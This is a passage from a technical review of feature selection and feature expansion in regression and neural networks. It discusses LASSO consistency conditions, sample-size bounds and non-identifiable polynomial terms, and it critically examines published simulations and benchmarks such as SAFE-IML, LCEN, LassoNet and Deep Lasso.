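As the problem grows, the probability of recovering the true terms with the right signs approaches 0 below this threshold, and approaches 1 above it if the analyst chooses a suitable $\lambda$ and the smallest true coefficient is not too close to zero. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate rose steeply around the threshold.

The formula gives about 98 samples for six true terms in a library of 2,024, and about 234 for six true terms in a library of 168 million. An 83,000-fold increase in library size therefore requires only 2.4 times as much data, whereas doubling the number of true terms roughly doubles the requirement. On this account, the size of an expanded library is more a computational problem than a statistical one.

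But the figures assume independent candidates. For correlated Gaussian candidates, Wainwright's guarantee multiplies the leading part of the formula by a factor that includes $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds for every possible combination of signs. If $x$ is a true term and $x^3$ is a false one with a correlation of 0.92, the margin is at most 0.08, so $1/\epsilon^2$ alone exceeds 140. The resulting sample size is sufficient, but the LASSO may succeed with far fewer samples. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a polynomial library, because $x$ and $x^2$ cannot be jointly Gaussian.

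### Data that cannot decide

The eight-row table leaves open whether $x_3$ plays a part, and no selection method can settle the powers of $x_1$ from it either. There $x_1$ takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, so $x_1(x_1-1)(x_1-2)$ is zero in every row. Multiplying out gives $2x_1 = 3x_1^2 - x_1^3$, and the equations

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 3x_1^2 - x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$$

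both reproduce all eight outputs exactly. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 6 and the second predicts 0, so a single further measurement there would settle the matter.

This is one of many such coincidences. The cubic library has 20 terms and the table has eight rows, so at least 12 independent combinations of terms are zero in every row.

With more rows, the coincidences become approximate, but different powers of a variable can still be hard to distinguish when its values span a narrow range. Seber and Braatz tested LCEN on the relativistic energy equation, whose true terms are $m^2$ and $m^2v^2$ for mass $m$ and velocity $v$. With masses between 1 and 10 and 20 percent noise, LCEN selected the right terms, but its estimate of the coefficient of $m^2$ was off by 25 percent. They suspected that $m$, $m^2$ and $m^3$ are hard to tell apart over such a narrow range. When they extended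 the range of masses to 100, the error fell to 0.02 percent at the same noise level.

### Partial remedies

Other methods can succeed where the LASSO fails, provided the data distinguish the equations. Zhao and Yu say the LASSO fails because it shrinks the true coefficients too much, and the false terms then compensate. If there are more samples than candidates, fitting ordinary least squares and deleting small coefficients is consistent without the irrepresentable condition, although it may do worse than the LASSO in small samples. The adaptive LASSO fits twice and penalises a term less in the second fit if its first coefficient was large. For a linear model with a fixed number of candidates, it is consistent as long as no candidate is an exact linear combination of the others.

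Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection in 2010. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the LASSO on each, and keeps the terms that it selects in more than a chosen share $\pi$ of the halves, typically between 60 and 90 percent. If the LASSO keeps $k$ terms per half on average, the expected number of false terms in the final set is at most

$$\frac{k^2}{(2\pi-1)M}.$$

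With $k=10$, $\pi=0.9$ and $M = 2{,}024$, the bound is 0.06. It assumes that every false term has the same chance of selection and that the LASSO does no worse than random guessing. Expansion violates the first assumption, because when $x$ is the true term, the LASSO is much more likely to select $x^3$ by mistake than an unrelated term. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, the LASSO would probably select the false variable in almost every half-sample, so the variable would pass the stability test despite being false. Near-duplicates can also divide the selections between them. If the LASSO picks $x^2$ in half of the runs and $x^3$ in the rest, neither reaches 60 percent, although the data clearly support including one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also described a variant that varies the penalty on each term at random, and proved that it can be consistent where the ordinary LASSO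 is not.

Many statisticians also follow the rule that a model may include a product only if it also includes the inputs being multiplied. One reason is that the zero point of a scale is often arbitrary. If an effect is proportional to time multiplied by temperature in kelvin, rewriting it in degrees Celsius adds a separate term for time. Under the rule, the equation has the same terms on either scale. The rule also shortens the search, because 21 inputs have 210 pairwise products, but only six remain once the analyst has chosen four inputs.

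If extended to powers, the rule would reject the rival equation for the eight-row table, because that equation contains $x_1^2$ and $x_1^3$ without $x_1$. It would not reject the false interaction in $y = x_1+x_2$, since both inputs are already present. The rule is also wrong for laws in which zero has a physical meaning, such as kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, which has no separate term for mass or velocity. Murdoch and colleagues argue more generally that incorporating sparsity well requires understanding the data's specific structure. The product rule is an assumption about that structure, so an analyst needs some knowledge of the subject to decide whether to adopt it.

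### Reading one model among many

Real data rarely produce exact ties. More often, many equations fit almost equally well, a situation that Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose that the true relation is $y = x^2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that $x$ is uniform on $(0,1)$. Consider these three equations:

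$$y = x - \tfrac16, \qquad y = x^2, \qquad y = 2x^2 - x + \tfrac16 .$$

The true equation has a mean squared error of 0.090. The other two each have 0.0956, about 6 percent more, and with a few dozen samples an analyst often could not rule either out. Yet the coefficient of $x$ is $1$ in the first equation, $0$ in the second and $-1$ in the third. An analyst who saw only the third might conclude that $x$ has a negative effect that its square offsets, while one who saw only the first would report no curvature.

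In all three equations, $y$ rises by exactly 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. That conclusion is much safer than any claim about which power of $x$ is responsible. A careful analyst would therefore examine all the well-fitting models and report what they share, or give the range of each variable's importance across them. The same caution applies to a SHAP explanation of a network, because another network with nearly the same error may give the inputs different importance.

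### Results for neural networks

Selection inside a network is harder to analyse because different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved a first consistency result for networks with one hidden layer and the smooth tanh activation. The proof assumed that the true network had no redundant units and that the fitted network was the same size. Later that year, their *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* removed that restriction and extended the proof to deep networks.

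The method groups all the first-layer weights attached to one input and penalises the size of each group, so that an input drops out as a whole. It then fits the network again with a heavier penalty on the inputs that had small weights in the first fit.

- The true function is one that the chosen network can represent exactly.
- The activations are analytic, which includes tanh but excludes the widely used ReLU, because ReLU has a kink at zero.
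- The number of inputs and the size of the network stay fixed as the data grow.
- The inputs have a positive, continuous density on an open region, so they can vary in every direction.

The theorem also applies to the weights that minimise the penalised error, which gradient descent may not find. In 100 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 samples and ten relevant inputs out of 50, the two-fit method identified exactly the right inputs 63 times. The single-fit version never did, usually because it kept irrelevant inputs.

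The density assumption excludes most polynomial libraries. The points $(x, x^2)$ lie on a curve, which has no area, so they cannot have a density in the plane. The same problem arises whenever there are more terms than original inputs. Dinh and Ho's theorem can therefore apply to a network that selects among the original inputs, but not to one that selects among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$.

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these assumptions. It selects original inputs without training a network or listing derived features. The method multiplies each output by a matrix computed from the inputs and averages the results. By Stein's formula, this average estimates the function's average curvature in every direction, and the method keeps the inputs that feature strongly in the main directions. An interaction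 such as $x_1x_2$ produces curvature, so the method can detect it without a library of candidate terms. A purely linear effect has no curvature, so it violates an assumption in the paper's theorem for networks. The guarantee covers a broad class of continuous functions but requires on the order of $p^2$ samples for $p$ inputs. With a preliminary screening step and Gaussian inputs, the requirement drops to the order of $s\log p$, where $s$ is the number of relevant inputs, which is similar to Wainwright's result.

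Three papers from 2026 define success in ways that allow for interchangeable weights. *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) measures the distance to a set of equivalent networks and proves that the weights on unimportant inputs vanish. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires the right number of variables, internal representations and nonzero weights. On its own, that definition would also accept the wrong variables, as long as there were the right number of them. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) selects features that the network constructs. It states that if fewer features represent the function equally well, no method can consistently tell the larger number from the smaller.

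*Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) offers exact sparsity guarantees without assumptions about the data. The guarantees concern the network's internal parts, so a network with very few units may still use every input.

### When the library lacks the true terms

Zhao and Yu's theorems and Wainwright's all assume that the true terms are in the library. Kepler's law shows what can happen otherwise. Let $y = x^{3/2}$ without noise, with $x$ uniform on $(0,1)$, and fit a quadratic. The best one is

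$$y \approx -0.02 + 0.46x + 0.57x^2 .$$

The fitted quadratic explains 99.97 percent of the variance, with a typical error of 0.005, yet neither power of $x$ in it belongs to the law. Its accuracy doesn't reveal that the terms are wrong, but changing the range of $x$ does. If $x$ runs from 0 to 4, the best coefficients become 0.91 and 0.29, whereas those of a true equation would stay the same. The first quadratic predicts 10.95 at $x = 4$, where the correct value is 8.

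The quadratic at least identifies the right original input, but an incomplete library can also lead the LASSO to select the wrong one. Suppose that $y = x_1^2$, that $x_1$ is spread evenly around zero, and that the library contains no squares. Then $x_1$ is uncorrelated with the output, so the LASSO does not select it. If another input $x_2$ rises and falls with $x_1^2$, the LASSO will select $x_2$ instead. Seber and Braatz mention a claim that, given thousands of samples, the LASSO consistently selects the right inputs even when the true relation is nonlinear, though with distorted coefficients. They add that other researchers dispute this claim.

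## Simulations in which the true answer is known

In a simulation, a researcher writes an equation, generates data from it, and checks whether a method recovers the equation. Wei tested SAFE-IML this way twice. The first stage did well both times, but the second-stage network did not improve on it in either test.

### Three inputs among a thousand

Wei's first experiment has 1,000 independent inputs, each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only three of them affect the output:

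$$y = x_{10} + 2x_{20} - 3x_{30} + \xi .$$

The noise $\xi$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the data consist of 50 training samples and 50 test samples. Wei ran sparse Bayesian learning and adaptive orthogonal search (a relative of orthogonal least squares), and reports that the first stage picked exactly the three true inputs.

| Input | True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | Reported ERR | Expected ERR |
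|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{30}$ | $-3$ | $-2.92$ | 64.3% | 63.2% |
| $x_{20}$ | $2$ | $2.01$ | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| $x_{10}$ | $1$ | $1.01$ | 7.4% | 7.0% |

The last column is each squared coefficient divided by the output variance, 14.25. Because the inputs are independent and have equal variance, ERR is a reasonable measure of importance here, unlike in the eight-row table.

The problem is easier than most with 1,000 inputs. The input $x_{30}$ explains 63 percent of the output's variance, $x_{20}$ explains 76 percent of what is left, and $x_{10}$ explains 80 percent of what is left after that. With 50 samples, the best of the 997 irrelevant inputs would typically explain about 21 percent by chance, so a forward search is unlikely to select one of them before the relevant inputs. Wei describes applying the method to "the available 100 samples", which may mean that the selection also used the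 test half. Even so, the selection would probably have been the same because the signals are so strong.

The second-stage network received the three selected inputs and reached a mean squared error of about 0.000001 on the training data. The true equation would have an error of about 0.25 on the same data, because that is the variance of the noise. The network had therefore memorised the noise in its 50 training samples, and Wei found that it predicted the test data less accurately than the first-stage equation.

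SHAP ranked the three inputs in the same order as ERR, which Wei presents as confirmation. This agreement adds little evidence, because the two measures must give the same order in a linear equation with independent, equally spread inputs. In that case, the average size of a SHAP value is proportional to the coefficient, and ERR is proportional to the coefficient's square. The proportions therefore differ, at 3 to 2 to 1 for SHAP and 9 to 4 to 1 for ERR.

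For comparison, Wei trained a network on all 1,000 inputs. It fitted the training data well but predicted the test data poorly, and its SHAP values did not single out the three true inputs. Selection clearly helped, but expansion could not have, because the true equation is linear in the original inputs. Wei gives no library size for this experiment, but expansion would have made the search harder. By Wainwright's formula for the LASSO, finding three true terms takes about 45 samples with 1,000 candidates and about 118 with the full cubic library. The experiment had fewer than 118 samples in total.

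### Polynomial stand-ins

The second experiment does need expansion. It has 21 independent inputs, each uniform on $(-1,1)$, and the output is

$$y = x_2|x_5| + x_8 + x_{13}\sin(x_{13}) + \frac{4x_{20}}{1+e^{x_{21}}} + \xi ,$$

with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Wei used 100 samples for training and 100 for testing, and a cubic library of 2,024 terms. Of the four parts of the equation, only $x_8$ is in the library, so the first stage cannot recover the true equation. It selected six terms.

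| Selected term | Fitted coefficient | Best polynomial approximation | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{20}$ | 2.0243 | 2 | 72.44% |
| $x_8$ | 0.9977 | 1 | 11.28% |
| $x_{13}^2$ | 0.9230 | 0.886 | 6.64% |
| $x_{20}x_{21}$ | $-0.9208$ | $-0.953$ | 4.29% |
| $x_2x_5^2$ | 0.9158 | 0.9375 | 4.49% |
| $x_2$ | 0.1843 | 0.1875 | 0.22% |

The third column comes from approximating each part of the true equation by least squares. Take $|x_5|$, which no polynomial matches exactly. The best approximation of $|x|$ by $a + bx^2$ on $(-1,1)$ has

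$$b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(|x|,x^2)}{\operatorname{var}(x^2)} = \frac{\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac15-\tfrac19} = 0.9375, \qquad a = \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 b = 0.1875 .$$

Multiplying by $x_2$ gives $0.1875x_2 + 0.9375x_2x_5^2$. The first stage selected both terms, with coefficients of 0.1843 and 0.9158. Similarly, $4/(1+e^x)$ is close to $2 - 0.953x$, and $x\sin x$ is close to $0.886x^2$. Five of the six selected terms are therefore polynomial approximations of functions that the library lacks.

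The method selected terms that use all six relevant inputs and none of the 15 irrelevant ones, but these terms do not form the true equation. The difference matters outside the range of the data, such as at $x_{20} = 1$ and $x_{21} = 3$, where the last part of the true equation contributes 0.19 to the output but the fitted terms contribute $-0.74$.

Within that range, the approximation is very close. The six terms have a total ERR of 99.34 percent, and noise accounts for roughly half a percent of the output's sum of squares, which leaves almost nothing unexplained. The second-stage network had a test $R^2$ of 0.9931 and a test mean squared error of 0.0147, of which noise accounts for about 0.01.

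Wei reports that the network's predictions were almost identical to those of the first stage. The network could in principle have done better, because the six terms contain enough information to reconstruct the true equation. For example, $x_{13}\sin(x_{13})$ depends only on $x_{13}^2$, and dividing $x_{20}x_{21}$ by $x_{20}$ gives $x_{21}$. But there was very little to gain, because replacing the true functions with their best polynomial approximations adds only about 0.002 to the mean squared error. A function that low-degree polynomials fit badly would have tested the second stage better.

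Wei again trained a comparison network on all the original inputs. It predicted the test data somewhat less well, and SHAP picked out $x_{20}$ and $x_8$ but not $x_2$, $x_5$, $x_{13}$ or $x_{21}$. The known equation gives Shapley values with average sizes of 1.00 for $x_{20}$, 0.50 for $x_8$, 0.25 for $x_2$, 0.22 for $x_{13}$, 0.12 for $x_{21}$ and 0.06 for $x_5$. Missing $x_2$ and $x_{13}$ is therefore a failure, but $x_5$ would have a short bar on the chart even if the network had learned the function perfectly.

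### Comparisons that SAFE-IML still needs

In both experiments, Wei compares the full method only with a network trained on every original input, so any improvement could come from selection, expansion or both. A third model that selects among the original inputs without expanding them would separate the two effects. In the second experiment, the best linear equation in the original inputs is $2x_{20} + x_8 + 0.5x_2$. It explains about 90 percent of the variance and leaves out $x_5$, $x_{13}$ and $x_{21}$, which have no linear relation with the output. The full method probably found those three inputs, and explained most of the remaining 10 percent, because of expansion. A selection method that handles nonlinear relations directly might also have found them, but Wei did not try one.

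Each experiment also uses a single random data set, and another draw of the data might well have produced a different set of terms. In the second experiment, Wei's 100 training samples barely exceed the threshold from Wainwright's formula. That formula assumes independent candidates, but the powers and products in this library are not independent. Wei and Billings's repeated runs showed that a single success is weak evidence of how often a method succeeds.

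The comparison networks may also have been weaker than necessary. Wei doesn't report their layer widths or any settings to prevent overfitting, and the first network had 1,000 inputs but only 50 training samples. Wei claims much better interpretability because the SHAP charts have three or six bars instead of 1,000 or 21. This is evidence that the model is smaller, but the explanations were not tested on readers.

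### Recovering known formulas with LCEN

The tests of LCEN use more equations and vary the noise. Their libraries also contain the true terms, so LCEN could recover the exact formula, which SAFE-IML could not do in its second experiment.

Seber and Braatz began with a linear equation in five inputs, $x_0$ to $x_4$, each uniform between 1 and 10. The coefficients of the first three are negative, and those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 4.3 and 9.0. LCEN searched a library with terms up to the third degree and returned only the five correct terms at every noise level. At the highest level, reported as 238 percent, the typical coefficient error was 0.059. The interaction $x_3x_4$, which is not in the equation, makes this selection difficult. It has a correlation of 0.67 with each of its factors, and because both factors have positive coefficients, the correlations add up to 1.34. This violates Zhao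 and Yu's condition, so the LASSO alone would tend to keep the interaction however much data were available. The clipping and refitting steps that follow the LASSO presumably removed it.

However, the tests at different noise levels may not be independent. Each time the noise doubled, the coefficient error almost exactly doubled, from 0.015 to 0.030 to 0.059, which suggests that Seber and Braatz rescaled a single random draw.

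A test of LCEN on correlated inputs added a little noise to $x_0$ to create a second input, $x_1$, and set $y = 2x_0 + 2x_1$ plus separate noise. When the noise that distinguished the inputs was greater than the noise in the output, LCEN kept both inputs and estimated their coefficients to within 5 percent. When the two noise levels were similar, the errors were between 5 and 10 percent. Both inputs belong in this equation, so the test shows that LCEN can keep a true input that resembles another, but not whether it can reject a false input that resembles a true one.

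LCEN's error in one coefficient of the relativistic energy equation jumped from 0.14 percent at 15 percent noise to 25 percent at 20 percent noise, while the error in the other coefficient stayed below 1 percent throughout. Shrinkage may have contributed to the jump, in addition to the narrow range of masses. When Seber and Braatz tested LCEN without its final fit on the wider range, the errors at 10 percent noise were similarly uneven, at 19 percent for one coefficient and 1.6 percent for the other. A version without clipping had errors of up to 47 percent, so clipping and the final fit both mattered.

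With little data, LCEN could also miss true terms. Seber and Braatz generated 30 training points from $y = x + 0.5x^2 + 0.1x^3 + 0.05x^4$ plus noise, and let cross-validation choose a maximum degree between 1 and 10. It mostly chose 4 at low noise, but once the noise variance exceeded about 30, it mostly chose 2, which excludes the cubic and quartic terms. Models with the degree fixed at 4 had the lowest test error at every noise level, so choosing 2 also made predictions less accurate.

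Two further tests use real measurements that follow a known physical law.

| Data | Observations | Law | Term selected | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's planets, 1619 | 6 | $T = ka^{3/2}$ | $a^{3/2}$ | 0.46% |
| Modern planets | 8 | $T = ka^{3/2}$ | $a^{3/2}$ | 0.07% |
| Star catalogue | 293 | $L = R^2T^4$ | $R^2T^4$ | 1.74% |

In Kepler's law, $T$ is the orbital period. LCEN found the law from only six planets, partly because Saturn's orbit is about 25 times as large as Mercury's, and over that range different powers of $a$ give very different values. The other law, the Stefan-Boltzmann law, relates a star's luminosity $L$ to its radius $R$ and surface temperature $T$, all measured relative to the Sun. LCEN selected only the correct term from a library that went up to the tenth degree, and the coefficient error was within the data's uncertainty of 2 to 3 percent.

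The star result may be less impressive than it appears. Astronomers often use this law to calculate a star's radius from its luminosity and temperature. If the radii in the catalogue were calculated this way, LCEN only recovered the formula that had produced one of its inputs.

In all of these tests, every original input affects the output, so LCEN had to reject false transformations of relevant inputs but never an irrelevant input. The tests support the claim that LCEN can recover a formula when the library contains it and the data cover a wide enough range. They provide little evidence about whether it can find a few relevant variables among many.

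### Networks surrounded by irrelevant inputs

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) studied that second problem with a benchmark in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* The figures below come from the extended version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), which revised the network settings.

Each artificial data set has 1,000 samples, a few inputs that determine a yes-or-no label, and a growing number of random inputs, up to a total of 2,048 in most data sets. In RING, the label is positive when two inputs place a point inside a ring. In XOR, two inputs divide a square into quarters, and the label is positive in two diagonally opposite quarters. Neither input alone helps predict the label. Two other data sets combine these patterns, and one of them adds a sum of two inputs. In the fifth, DAG, seven inputs cause the label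 and 74 others are only associated with it.

Every method ranks the inputs by importance. If $p$ inputs are relevant, the score is the percentage of them ranked in the top $p$. For the first four data sets, Passemiers and colleagues averaged the score over all the numbers of irrelevant inputs they tested. The bottom row of this selection from their results gives the expected score of a random ranking.

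| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG (causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, gradient | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Network, Shapley values | 33.3 | 55.3 | 32.9 | 52.8 | 14.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| Random forest, Shapley values | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
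| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 | – |

The gradient method measures how much the network's output changes when each input changes slightly. LassoNet is a network with a built-in penalty that removes inputs. Mutual information measures how much each input alone reveals about the label. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Random forests did much better than explanations of neural networks on all of the first four data sets except XOR. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, and splitting on either of the relevant XOR inputs alone does not separate the classes, so the splitting rule does not favor either one. Every method did badly on DAG. The best found only two of the seven causes on average, and most explanations of networks found one.

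The poor results for networks do not show that Shapley values are at fault, because the network had not learned the RING pattern. Shapley values identified both RING inputs every time when applied to a random forest, but only a third when applied to a neural network. With more than 32 inputs, the network's predictions on RING were close to guesswork, and an explanation of such a network cannot reveal which inputs matter. Passemiers and colleagues found that 64 purely random inputs were enough for their basic network to fit the labels of all 1,000 samples. They also searched for better network settings for up to 12 hours per data set, but the best networks still barely beat chance when there were many irrelevant inputs.

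Wei's comparison network was trained under even worse conditions, with 1,000 inputs and 50 training samples. Its failure to identify the three true inputs would be expected from the results of this benchmark, and it supports selecting inputs before training a network. The benchmark does not support using a second network afterwards, since random forests and LassoNet rank inputs without one.

The main result held in the revised version, which used different settings. The gradient method's score on RING rose from 25.8 to 31.8 percent, still far below the random forest's. The same team ran both versions, so the revised version is not an independent replication.

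In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in which they generated outputs from known formulas and added 100 irrelevant inputs, using 10,000 samples by default. Four methods of explaining the network identified the relevant inputs more reliably when the network predicted better. The same was true in an image test that placed a small picture at a fixed position on a noisy background. Gradient maps from two networks that never rose above chance accuracy scored 0.02 out of 1 for overlap with the picture, while those from a network with 83 percent accuracy scored 0.74.

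Shi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that gradients are enough to select features, which seems to contradict Passemiers and colleagues. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of data. Shi and colleagues had about 8,000 training samples for little more than 100 inputs, or nearly 80 per input. The other benchmark, at its largest size, had fewer samples than inputs. They also found that wider networks predicted less well, possibly because the extra units memorised irrelevant inputs.

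Neither benchmark includes a method that expands the inputs first. Another simulation, *Performance comparison of linear and non-linear feature selection methods*, shows that nonlinear selection does not always require expansion. It scored each method from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing relevant variables and for including irrelevant ones. Methods that detect nonlinear dependence between the original inputs and the output averaged 0.83, compared with 0.26 for linear methods. The linear methods improved with more data, but even with 5,000 samples, ordinary least squares reached only about 0.58 on discrete variables. The most useful addition to SAFE-IML's second experiment would be a comparison with one of these nonlinear methods.

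Expansion should help a great deal on XOR. If both relevant inputs are centred, the sign of their product determines the label exactly, so a single derived feature captures a pattern that neither input shows alone. With 2,048 original inputs, a quadratic library has about 2.1 million terms. The correct product would have an absolute correlation of 0.75 with the label, whereas the highest among the irrelevant terms in 1,000 samples would be about 0.16. A forward search should therefore find the product immediately, even though Passemiers and colleagues found that most methods fail at this size. The benefit would be less certain on RING, because the square of each relevant input has a correlation of only about 0.21 with the label, not far above what chance can produce.

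## Selection methods compared on real data

Nobody knows the true equation behind most real data, so researchers usually judge a selection method by how well a model predicts from the features the method keeps. Good predictions don't prove that those features are the right ones, but comparing predictions can show whether expansion improves on simpler approaches. The main alternative to expansion is to train a network on the original inputs and learn which ones to drop during training. The network can form products and nonlinear functions of the inputs itself, so the analyst doesn't have to build a library of candidate features.

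### Selecting original inputs during training

The simplest of these methods applies the group LASSO to the network's first layer. Let $L$ be the prediction error on the training data, and let $W_j$ be the weights that connect input $j$ to the first hidden layer. The method minimises

$$L + \lambda \sum_j \|W_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\|W_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Like the absolute value in the ordinary LASSO, this quantity has a kink at zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ sets all the weights of a weak input to zero together. Dinh and Ho's method is a refinement that fits the network twice.

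A penalty on the first layer does not directly measure how much the predictions depend on an input. In a network with ReLU units, for example, halving every weight and bias in the first layer and doubling the weights in the next leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the penalty.

LassoNet, which Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, introduced, attaches the penalty to a separate linear part of the model. The prediction is

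$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j x_j + g_W(x),$$

where $g_W$ is an ordinary network and the sum is a "skip connection" that links each input directly to the output. Training minimises

$$L + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j| \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \ \text{ for every hidden unit } k .$$

The constraint forces all the first-layer weights of input $j$ to zero when $\theta_j$ is zero, so the LASSO penalty on the linear part controls which inputs the whole network can use. LassoNet reduces to the LASSO when $M=0$, and the constraint has almost no effect when $M$ is very large. At the default $M=10$, a skip weight of 0.05 allows first-layer weights of up to 0.5.

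Lemhadri and colleagues compare this constraint to the rule that a product may enter a model only if its factors do too. The constraint still allows inputs without a linear effect, such as those in the XOR pattern, because $\theta_j$ only has to be nonzero and the rest of the network can cancel its contribution to the prediction. This may be why LassoNet did better on XOR than the other methods in the table from Passemiers and colleagues.

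Training starts with a dense network and gradually raises $\lambda$, so inputs drop out until none remain. This produces a sequence of networks with fewer and fewer inputs, and takes little more computation than training one network. Training from sparse to dense gave networks that predicted new data less well.

Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet by choosing 50 features from each of six data sets and training a new network on them. LassoNet matched or beat three rival selectors on every data set, but never beat the best of them by more than 2 percentage points. Compared with a network that used every feature, accuracy fell by between 0.4 points, on 561 measurements from a phone's sensors, and 6.8 points, on 617 measurements of spoken letters. Three of the data sets consisted of images, in which each feature is a pixel. Lemhadri and colleagues accept that selecting pixels does little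 for interpretability unless the images are aligned, because the same pixel can otherwise show different things in different images.

Deep Lasso comes from Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*. It penalises the sensitivity of the training error to each input:

$$L + \lambda\sum_j \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2} ,$$

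where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ in sample $i$. The gradient passes through every layer, so rescaling the weights without changing the predictions does not change the penalty. With squared error, the gradient for a sample is proportional to the network's error on it, so samples that the network already predicts well contribute little. If the model is linear and the penalty uses the gradient of the prediction instead of the error, that gradient is just the coefficient $\theta_j$, and the method reduces to the LASSO. After training, the square root for each input serves as its importance score, and the analyst keeps the inputs with the highest scores.

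### A benchmark with products among the candidates

Cherepanova and colleagues compared these methods on 12 real data sets, eight for classification and four for regression. To each one they added extra features of one of three types:

- random numbers
- copies of original inputs with noise added
- products of randomly chosen original inputs, which they call second-order features

The extra features made up 50 or 75 percent of the total. Each selector ranked all the features and kept the original number. The researchers then trained a new network on the selected features, either a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an ordinary fully connected network, or an FT-Transformer, which uses attention to weigh features against each other. They tuned the settings of both the selectors and the networks and averaged the results over ten random starts.

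Random features were the easiest to remove. With these features present, the MLP trained without selection had the worst average rank, which supports Wei's decision to select features before training. The FT-Transformer handled random features about as well as XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The benefit of selecting first therefore depends on the network.

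The condition with products is closest to feature expansion, and the selectors agreed least on feature rankings in this condition. They also kept more of the products than of the random features, which is not necessarily a mistake because a product may be more useful than the inputs it comes from. The following results are for an MLP when 75 percent of the features were products. They give accuracy in percent for the first eight data sets and prediction error, for which lower is better, for the next four.

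| Data set | No selection | LASSO | First-layer group LASSO | LassoNet | XGBoost | Deep Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 45.9 | 95.9 |
| Covertype | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| Eye Movements | 63.0 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| Gesture | 59.8 | 51.9 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Helena | 38.8 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
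| Higgs | 80.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Jannis | 71.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Otto | 79.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| California Housing (error) | 0.451 | 0.434 | 0.452 | 0.454 | 0.495 | 0.448 |
| House 16K (error) | 0.542 | 0.554 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.588 | 0.568 |
| Microsoft (error) | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Year (error) | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
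| Average rank | 4.92 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 2.17 |

Deep Lasso had the best average rank in this benchmark. It also came first when products made up half the features, with a rank of 2.67 for the MLP and 2.41 for the FT-Transformer. Cherepanova and colleagues, who invented Deep Lasso and designed and ran the benchmark, call this a significant advantage, but ranks do not measure the size of the differences. Over the eight classification data sets, the average accuracy was 73.8 percent with Deep Lasso, 73.7 with the first-layer group LASSO and 73.2 with no selection. LassoNet, which had won or tied every comparison its own inventors ran, finished in the middle.

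Selection sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. Selecting features with XGBoost cut accuracy on ALOI, a collection of object images, from 95.2 to 45.9 percent. Testing each feature's relation with the output individually worked well for removing random features, but it cut accuracy on Covertype from 96.9 to 48.8 percent when the extra features were products. Using no selection was safer than either method and ranked above both.

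Because Deep Lasso kept the same number of features in every condition, the results also indicate how much the products helped. When the extra features were random numbers, the best a selector could normally do was recover the original inputs. Replacing the random numbers with products raised the accuracy of the MLP after Deep Lasso from 56.9 to 64.7 percent on Eye Movements, from 72.1 to 74.0 on Jannis and from 81.4 to 82.1 on Higgs. Accuracy on Gesture rose from 47.9 to 58.2 percent, but a random forest had reached 61.0 percent by choosing among the original inputs and random numbers, so products were not necessary for that gain. The differences on the other eight data sets were small, with products doing better on some and worse on others. Expansion therefore helped the network clearly on only one data set and slightly on two, probably because an MLP can learn most useful products from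 the original inputs.

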